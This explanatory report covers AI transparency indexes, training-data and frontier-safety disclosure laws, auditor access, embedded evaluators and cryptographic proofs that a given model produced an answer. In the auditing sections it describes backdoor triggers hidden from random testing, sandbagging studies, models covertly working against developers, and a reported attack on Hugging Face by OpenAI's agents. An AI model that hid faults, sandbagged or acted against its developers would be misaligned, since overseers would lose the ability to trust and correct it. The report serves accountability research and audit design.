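The fall of 17 points overstates the change. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, while 55 were new and many of the others became stricter. For example, earlier editions gave a point for describing a model's abilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but in 2025 a company had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

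The set of companies in the index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined, and these four averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, so roughly two thirds of the drop in the overall average came from the change in which companies were included.

Scores also depend on who writes the report. In 2025, companies that wrote their own averaged 54, while those that left it to the researchers averaged 25. A company can supply facts that outsiders can't find, and companies willing to write a report are probably more open anyway. This also helps explain the earlier rise, because the researchers gathered all the information themselves in 2023, while every company wrote its own report in 2024. But the rise was partly real, since the companies published new information on about 17 indicators each.

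Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The seven companies that wrote their own in both years averaged about 56 in 2024 and 54 in 2025, despite the stricter indicators. Some companies' scores changed much more than the average. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other five all lost points, with Meta down 29 and OpenAI down 14.

The most convincing evidence of a decline is that some companies stopped giving out facts they had given before.

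| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 1.2 trillion tokens of training data | Nothing |
| AI21 Labs | 6 × 10²³ calculations in training | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure supplied the computing power | Nothing |
| Meta | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | The type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number of chips |

The two columns describe successive models, so these companies left out facts about the new model that they had provided about the old one, but did not retract anything. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late with its report on Gemini 2.5, which led British lawmakers to question whether Google had kept its public commitments. The share of invited companies that agreed to write a report also fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025,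 according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Several leading companies therefore became more secretive, but the industry as a whole changed much less than the headline figure suggests.

Wan and colleagues expected European law to raise scores for training data in the 2026 edition, which does not appear to have been published yet.

### What a point is worth

The index records whether a company has disclosed something, but the researchers cannot check most of the answers. Disclosures can be hard to check even in court. In a copyright case in September 2026, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period that it had used for training. The judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Meta's opponents could at least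 challenge its list before a judge, which nobody can do with an answer given to the index.

A point is also a poor measure of how useful the information is. A company earns one point for listing the technical standards that let its model work with other software, and one for testing the model's risks before release and publishing the results. It can also earn a point by explaining that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it. This is fair to a small firm that rents its computers, but the public still doesn't get the figure. IBM's score of 95 shows that it made a serious effort to answer the researchers' questions, but a bank choosing a model would still need to read the answers to judge how useful they are.

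### Europe's training-data summaries

The EU's AI Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". Since 2 August 2025, companies that release new ones in Europe have had to do the following:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request,
- give companies that build on the model the information they need,
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and
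- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training.

Only the summary is meant for the public. Developers who release a model free under an open-source licence must still publish the summary, but they are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Companies with systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

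The summary has to follow a template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". It covers public datasets, licensed data, web crawling, users' data and synthetic data. Companies can give less detail about licensed data, which protects some of their trade secrets. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, companies must publish the summary on their website and wherever they distribute the model, no later than the model's release in the EU. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models that were on sale before August 2025.

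The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) emphasises that the summaries are supposed to help people enforce their rights, including copyright. It develops a method for grading the summaries, which the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, uses to track compliance.

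Five days after enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries and 20 more that appeared to be missing. By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that apparently lacked one. The number of summaries had doubled in four months, but the share of listed models with one stayed at about two thirds.

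Both December figures are uncertain. The 46 include Writer's Palmyra X5, which was already on sale by May 2025 and may therefore have until 2027. Alibaba and Moonshot AI are in neither list, although both offer well-known models. Some of the increase in summaries may reflect better searching. AIAL had trouble finding them in August, when OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation.

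The missing summaries include those for several versions of IBM's Granite 4. IBM came first in an index of voluntary disclosure, but it had apparently not published these summaries, which the law requires. It may have published much of the same information elsewhere, but people comparing companies need it in the standard form.

### How specific are they?

AIAL had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by December, once for transparency and once for usefulness.

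| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 4 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness. The best grades went mostly to small or public projects, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Their summaries show that a developer can fill in the template well. However, Pleias trains on text it is free to use, so it has less reason than most companies to fear what a copyright owner might find.

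The grades reflect AIAL's view of what the law requires, but its specific complaints are easier to judge. The template asks which web domains a company crawled, and in August AIAL found that no company had named them. Many companies mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. A newspaper that knows the version can check whether its articles are in it, but without that information it would have to search more than a decade of archives and still wouldn't know which of them the company had used. Some companies also left out the names of their own crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them.

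Other statements were too vague to test. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter out illegal content, which would be true whether or not it had used them for the model in question.

Still, the law has changed what companies publish. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero in the 2025 index for disclosing where their training data came from, and all three have now published summaries. In August, AIAL could find a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. By December, it had also found summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. The threat of fines is a plausible reason, although AIAL's data can't separate its effect from that of the original deadline. The AI Office is reportedly investigating compliance, and if it fined a company for an uninformative summary, companies would learn how much detail they have to give.

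### California's AB 2013

California passed a similar law, AB 2013, in September 2024. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data before offering a generative AI system to Californians (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

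The summary must address 12 topics, including who owns the data or where it came from, roughly how much there is, whether the developer bought it, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected it. There is no standard form for the summary.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the requirements became vaguer in the legislature. An early draft required "a description" of the data. After industry objections, legislators changed this to a high-level summary, allowed ranges instead of exact amounts and limited the law to generative AI.

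The resulting disclosures are just as general. OpenAI says it uses public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini. Google acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material, but an illustrator can't learn from the statement whether Google used her drawings.

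AB 2013 sets no penalties and names no agency to enforce it. California's attorney general could sue under a general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private person would have to show that the missing disclosure itself had cost them money. Shen and colleagues argue that a company may therefore find it cheaper to say too little than to admit something that could lead to a copyright suit. Anthropic, for example, paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a case about pirated books. A state that wants honest summaries would need much larger penalties, or some assurance that a company's admissions in a summary will not be the main evidence against it, though such an assurance would understandably anger authors.

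AB 2013 does not let companies leave out trade secrets, which is a central issue in xAI's lawsuit to block the law. xAI argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product and that xAI has not identified a single secret it would have to reveal. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

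California's two arguments weaken each other a little, because summaries too general to reveal secrets probably don't help people compare products very much.

### Safety reports for the most powerful models

Other disclosure laws are mainly about safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers commonly publish safety test results in model cards. But developers have largely chosen what to include, and California's legislature found that not all developers' reports were "consistent and sufficient", according to a passage reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules and cases. The legislature responded with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

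SB 53 applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, about 170 times the number AI21 Labs reported in 2024. They must publish a report on each new model with basic facts such as its intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. These larger companies must also publish a framework for managing such risks, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days.

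Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days, and large developers must regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Outsiders therefore have a harder time judging compliance with this law than with AB 2013.

A company can black out trade secrets, or details that would endanger security, in the documents it publishes. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This seems better than AB 2013, which doesn't address trade secrets, because readers learn that something is missing while the company keeps its secret. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework, which gives the framework some force but also gives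 the company a reason to promise little in it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to resemble SB 53, but developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

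| | EU AI Act | AB 2013 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public gets | A summary of training content | A summary of training data | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Safety frameworks and reports on new models |
| Officials get | Technical documents on request; incident reports for systemic-risk models | Nothing extra | Incident reports; summaries of internal risks | Incident reports |
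| Trade secrets | Less detail on licensed data | No exemption | Companies can redact them | Companies can redact them |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | In force; xAI's appeal pending | In force since January | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Information for whom?

Complaints about these laws often come from people who wanted something the laws were not written to provide. Shen and colleagues call this a specification gap, and for each purpose people have in mind, they identify the least information that would serve it.

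| What someone wants to know | What they would need |
|---|---|
| Does this product use personal data at all? | A general statement |
| Is my book or my name in the training data? | A search tool that answers yes or no |
| Does the data represent people like my customers? | A large random sample, or all the data |
| Did the developer pay its data workers fairly? | Details of who did the work and on what terms |

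AB 2013 requires the general statement. Authors would probably find the search tool far more useful than another paragraph about "publicly available data", but no current law requires it. These laws also don't require the sample or the facts about workers.

Dunstan Allison-Hope and Sam Wallace, who have both spent decades on corporate reporting about the environment and human rights, argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026) that companies should first ask who will use a report and for what decision. An investor wants to know about financial risks, while a researcher may want test results that mean little to the investor. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want companies to report regularly and in a standard format, so that readers can compare companies and years. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted recommendations of this kind, and Allison-Hope advises it,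 so they are promoting their own approach. But AIAL's experience supports their call for a standard format, since it could compare 64 summaries only because the EU had prescribed a template.

A drawback of this approach is that whoever defines the audience can leave people out. A company might prefer to write for investors rather than for the authors whose books it used. Some readers also find unexpected uses for information, as Tang and colleagues did when they found an error in PolyPythia's records. A law could reasonably set a minimum for particular readers without discouraging companies from publishing more.

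Even clear labels written for a specific audience can fail if nobody checks them. Shen and colleagues point out that American food labels, which inspire frequent calls for AI "nutrition labels", have been unreliable. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. From 1998 to 2008, it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data disclosures are harder to check than vitamin content, which a laboratory can measure, because an inspector can't determine from a finished model whether its developer listed all the data.

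### Cost and competition

Disclosure takes staff time. Companies had four to six weeks to write their reports for the index, and one declined because its team was too busy. The work is a greater burden for a start-up with ten employees than for Google, which is an argument for revenue thresholds like the one in SB 53. But the work can't explain most of the secrecy. The three highest scorers in 2025 were IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, and the last two are much smaller than Google or Meta. All three sell mainly to businesses, whose lawyers and engineers ask for this kind of information before they buy. Companies with millions of ordinary users face less of that pressure.

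The worry about competitors has more substance. xAI told the appeals court that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. Google told the index that figures for computing power, together with other facts, could let competitors work out its methods. A common rule of thumb shows how:

calculations in training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data.

In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ calculations to train a model on 1.2 trillion tokens. Dividing the first figure by six times the second suggests that the model has roughly 83 billion parameters, if training went through the data once. A rival could use such an estimate to judge what size of model to build. A company can therefore have a sound reason to withhold one of the two figures, even though neither reveals much alone.

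That reasoning does not cover everything companies withhold. A rival probably could not copy a model from its total water use or the results of a safety test. Anthropic used the same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 indicators, which suggests that it did not weigh each one separately. Google's reasons were more specific. Yet both companies described how they protect their weights from theft, where one might expect secrecy to matter most.

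Companies could also give approximate figures instead of withholding them. AB 2013 allows ranges for the size of a dataset. If AI21 Labs had reported training on 1 to 10 trillion tokens, the same calculation would have put its model between 10 and 100 billion parameters. A rival would learn little from that, but a reader could still tell that the company had trained on trillions of tokens rather than billions.

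## Can outsiders check a system without publishing everything?

A company that won't publish its training data can still show it to an inspector who agrees to keep it secret. Financial auditors have long worked this way. What an inspector can learn about an AI system depends largely on which parts the company lets them examine.

### Four kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe what auditors can do with different kinds of access. They call access to parameters "white-box" and access to training data, documents and technical help from the developer's staff "outside-the-box". Staff have their own row in this report's table because companies often treat interviews separately.

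| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do | A question this can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Choose inputs and read the results | Does the score change if only the applicant's birthplace changes? |
| Parameters | Study internal activity, calculate which inputs would cause a failure, train the model further | Can someone make the model fail, or bring out abilities that it doesn't normally show? |
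| Training data and documents | Read the data, code, internal test results and records of decisions | Where did a fault come from, and did the developer know about it? |
| Staff | Interview the people who built the system | What did nobody write down? |

Auditors can also have intermediate, or "grey-box", access. They might see the probability that a model gives to each possible next word, but not the model's weights. This can reveal that the model very nearly answered "refuse" when it answered "approve".

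More access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. An auditor with every weight in a credit model still could not tell whether the people who labelled its training data were biased. An auditor who had all the documents but could not run the model would have to trust the developer's test results.

### What random tests miss

Suppose a fault affects a proportion p of inputs, and an auditor who sees only outputs tests n inputs at random. The chance that every test misses the fault is

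(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault affects one input in 1,000, then 1,000 tests have about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing it. With 3,000 tests, the chance falls to about 5%. A bank that handled a million applications a year would make the mistake on about 1,000 of them.

If a fault affects a fraction p of inputs, an auditor needs about 3/p tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A fault that affects one input in a million therefore takes about three million tests. A computer can easily run a small credit model three million times, but nobody can read three million answers from a chatbot.

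The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the test inputs resemble those in real use and that the auditor recognises the fault on sight. A single wrongful refusal looks much like a justified one. Someone may also have planted the fault, which can make it harder to find. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular string of eight letters, the auditor has about 209 billion strings to try. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests in advance can correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

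An auditor with the parameters of an image classifier can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, then make the most damaging changes instead of searching at random. This is harder with text, because letters can't be changed by small amounts, but researchers have found ways around that. Researchers used open models to develop some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2, so even some successful attacks from outside relied on full access to a different model.

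Casper and colleagues also explain how access to a model's parameters could help show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot gives conservatives and liberals different answers to please each group. Reading conversations can't rule this out, because the next one might be different. But if nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished users who had said they were conservative from those who had said they were liberal, the model would have no basis for treating them differently. This would be stronger evidence, though an auditor who finds no such distinction may have used a method too weak to detect it.

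An auditor with access to the parameters can also train the model further. Developers try to remove dangerous abilities before release, but training on a few new examples can sometimes bring them back. This risk matters a great deal if the developer plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, which lets auditors test a system's outputs. These tests show how the actual system behaves in practice, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk than stronger access. The argument holds for questions about results, such as whether COMPAS's error rates differed by race. Outputs are much weaker evidence that a system has no rare or deliberately hidden fault.

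### Planted faults and a real review

Researchers can study auditors by planting a fault in a model and asking other people to find it. In a blind auditing experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), teams with different levels of access to a language model searched for an objective planted in it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Because the researchers in such games know what the fault is, they can tell when an auditor misses it. In a real audit, a careless auditor and a thorough one may both report finding nothing. However, a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that develops by accident.

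A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, shows how documents can help outsiders check a company's claims. Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. It based this partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026), which also received material that Anthropic had not published, found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

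METR said that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Testing the model, however, could not have revealed the miscounted answer.

### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

Companies worry that auditors will leak their models or methods. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of protection. In one, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and lets auditors run their analyses remotely. Auditors might develop their tests on a mock model before submitting them to run on the real one. Designing such a service is difficult because some results that look harmless, such as certain products of weights and activations, can let an outsider reconstruct the weights.

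Alternatively, auditors can work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's 300 or more inspectors visit nuclear sites. The third protection is legal. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements, and American law restricts their conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues point out that a company's own staff may pose a greater risk of leaks than its auditors, since AI developers regularly recruit one another's researchers. This is a good reply to companies that cite leaks as a reason to refuse all access, but each additional person with access still adds some risk.

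### Evaluators inside the companies

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies also use new models internally long before they sell them. Apollo, which tests models for signs of scheming, was seeking to work inside a company, but its point about timing is sound.

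Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning in a pilot in February and March 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

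On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | How much it can choose | What it can tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It assesses four agreed claims | Two reports, after any redaction of confidential information |
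| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | It sets its own priorities within that run | Its findings, after any redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar problems | It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | Activity inside models during training | Its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work progresses |

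#### Who chooses the scope?

OpenAI chose the general subjects. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), it had already published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September. METR has the most freedom of the four, but if the worst behaviour occurred in a different training run, METR would not be looking there. At Anthropic, METR's employee-like access should make it easier to follow up unexpected findings without negotiating for each document.

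OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access falls short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before a substantive conversation, which might well discourage an employee with a complaint. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

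#### What can the company remove?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report under Anthropic's new arrangement, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

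A few weeks earlier, METR had published another review under much weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen only the risk report, so they had few secrets to reveal. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness. An auditor who sees more will usually have more to leave out, and readers will have to trust more of the auditor's judgment.

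OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. Without that explanation, readers could mistake a question Apollo couldn't investigate for a problem it had ruled out.

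Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although internal use is one of the main reasons for having evaluators inside the company. Its full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee could act on a problem that the public never hears about.

#### Who pays?

Transluce is taking no payment for its six-week pilot, but OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and office space. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. This rule is sensible because some employers in New York paid for audits of their hiring software and then declined to publish the audits.

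An evaluator can depend on a company without being paid by it. Transluce hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Such work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check. A law that guaranteed access would reduce this dependence more than a ban on payment would, because a company could not then punish a critical report by withdrawing access.

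### Proving which rule made a decision

Even after an evaluator has spent months on a model, customers have to trust that the company is running that same model. Cryptography can help. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed that organisations commit to a decision rule in advance and later prove that they followed it, without making the rule public.

The lender's rule was score = 2 × income − 3 × debt, with a pass mark of 50. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scored 35. Suppose the lender wants to keep the weights, 2 and −3, secret.

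1. Before it accepts any applications, the lender publishes a commitment to each weight. For a weight w, it picks a secret random number r and publishes C = gʷ × hʳ. Here g and h are public numbers, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. The random number hides the weight. The lender also can't switch to another weight later, because finding one that gives the same C would take an impractical amount of computation.
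2. The applicant combines the two commitments with her own details by calculating C₁⁴⁰ × C₂¹⁵. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the result is g³⁵ × hᴿ, where R = 40r₁ + 15r₂. This is a commitment to her score, and she has calculated it without knowing either weight.
3. The lender tells her that the score is 35 and gives her R. She calculates g³⁵ × hᴿ herself and checks that it matches.

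She now knows that the lender used the weights it had fixed in advance. But if she compared scores with another applicant, they could probably work out both weights. The lender can avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender would prove only that the committed weights put her score below 50, without giving her the score.

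A neural network is harder because it involves billions of multiplications and many steps that are not simple sums. Proof systems use random checks so that checking a proof doesn't require repeating them all. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes a billion steps. But you can choose a list of 1,000 random numbers, x, and check whether A(Bx) = Cx, which takes about three million. If the random numbers come from a large enough range, a wrong answer will almost never pass. A zero-knowledge system uses more elaborate checks of this kind and masks the numbers so that they don't reveal the weights.

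### What proofs cost in 2026

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) described zero-knowledge checking of language models as thousands of times slower than running them normally, and so infeasible for large models. The technique became much faster later that year.

| System | Model | Speed of proof |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | About 174 tokens a minute |
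| DeepProve | Gemma 3, from Google | About 86 tokens a minute |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens a second |

Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepProve* that checking one of their proofs takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Proving a 500-token answer takes almost six minutes at 86 tokens a minute, although spreading the work across several machines raised DeepProve's top speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November, would need about four and a half seconds for the same answer, at the speed Razzaq (2026) gives for a single H100 chip in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. The systems ran on different models and equipment, so the table doesn't compare the methods fairly, but it does show that proofs are no longer limited to tiny models.

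Proving that an answer came from the promised model is still expensive. FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. If an answer cost one cent to produce, proving it would cost 70 to 95 cents. Few customers would pay that for every answer, but a company could prove a random 1% and not quite double its costs. If it had secretly used a cheaper model for 300 answers, the chance that none of them would be checked is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company must not know which answers it will have to prove until after it has given them, or it could use the promised model only for those.

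Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests several uses for proofs of inference. A customer could detect that a reseller had substituted a cheaper model, without the reference copy that statistical tests need. A company could detect that an attacker had tampered with its answers. Regulators could check compliance with limits on AI development. For audits, perhaps the most useful application is proving that the model now in use is the one that outside evaluators tested, which *AViD Workshop 2026* describes. If the developer has modified the model since then, the evaluators' results may no longer apply.

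A proof of this kind shows that a company applied the rule it had committed to, but not that the rule is good. A lender could commit to a model that favours people born in January and give every refused applicant a valid proof that it had followed the model. The proof also doesn't show that the inputs are accurate. If the lender's records still include a debt that an applicant has repaid, the lender could wrongly refuse her and still prove that it had applied the model correctly.
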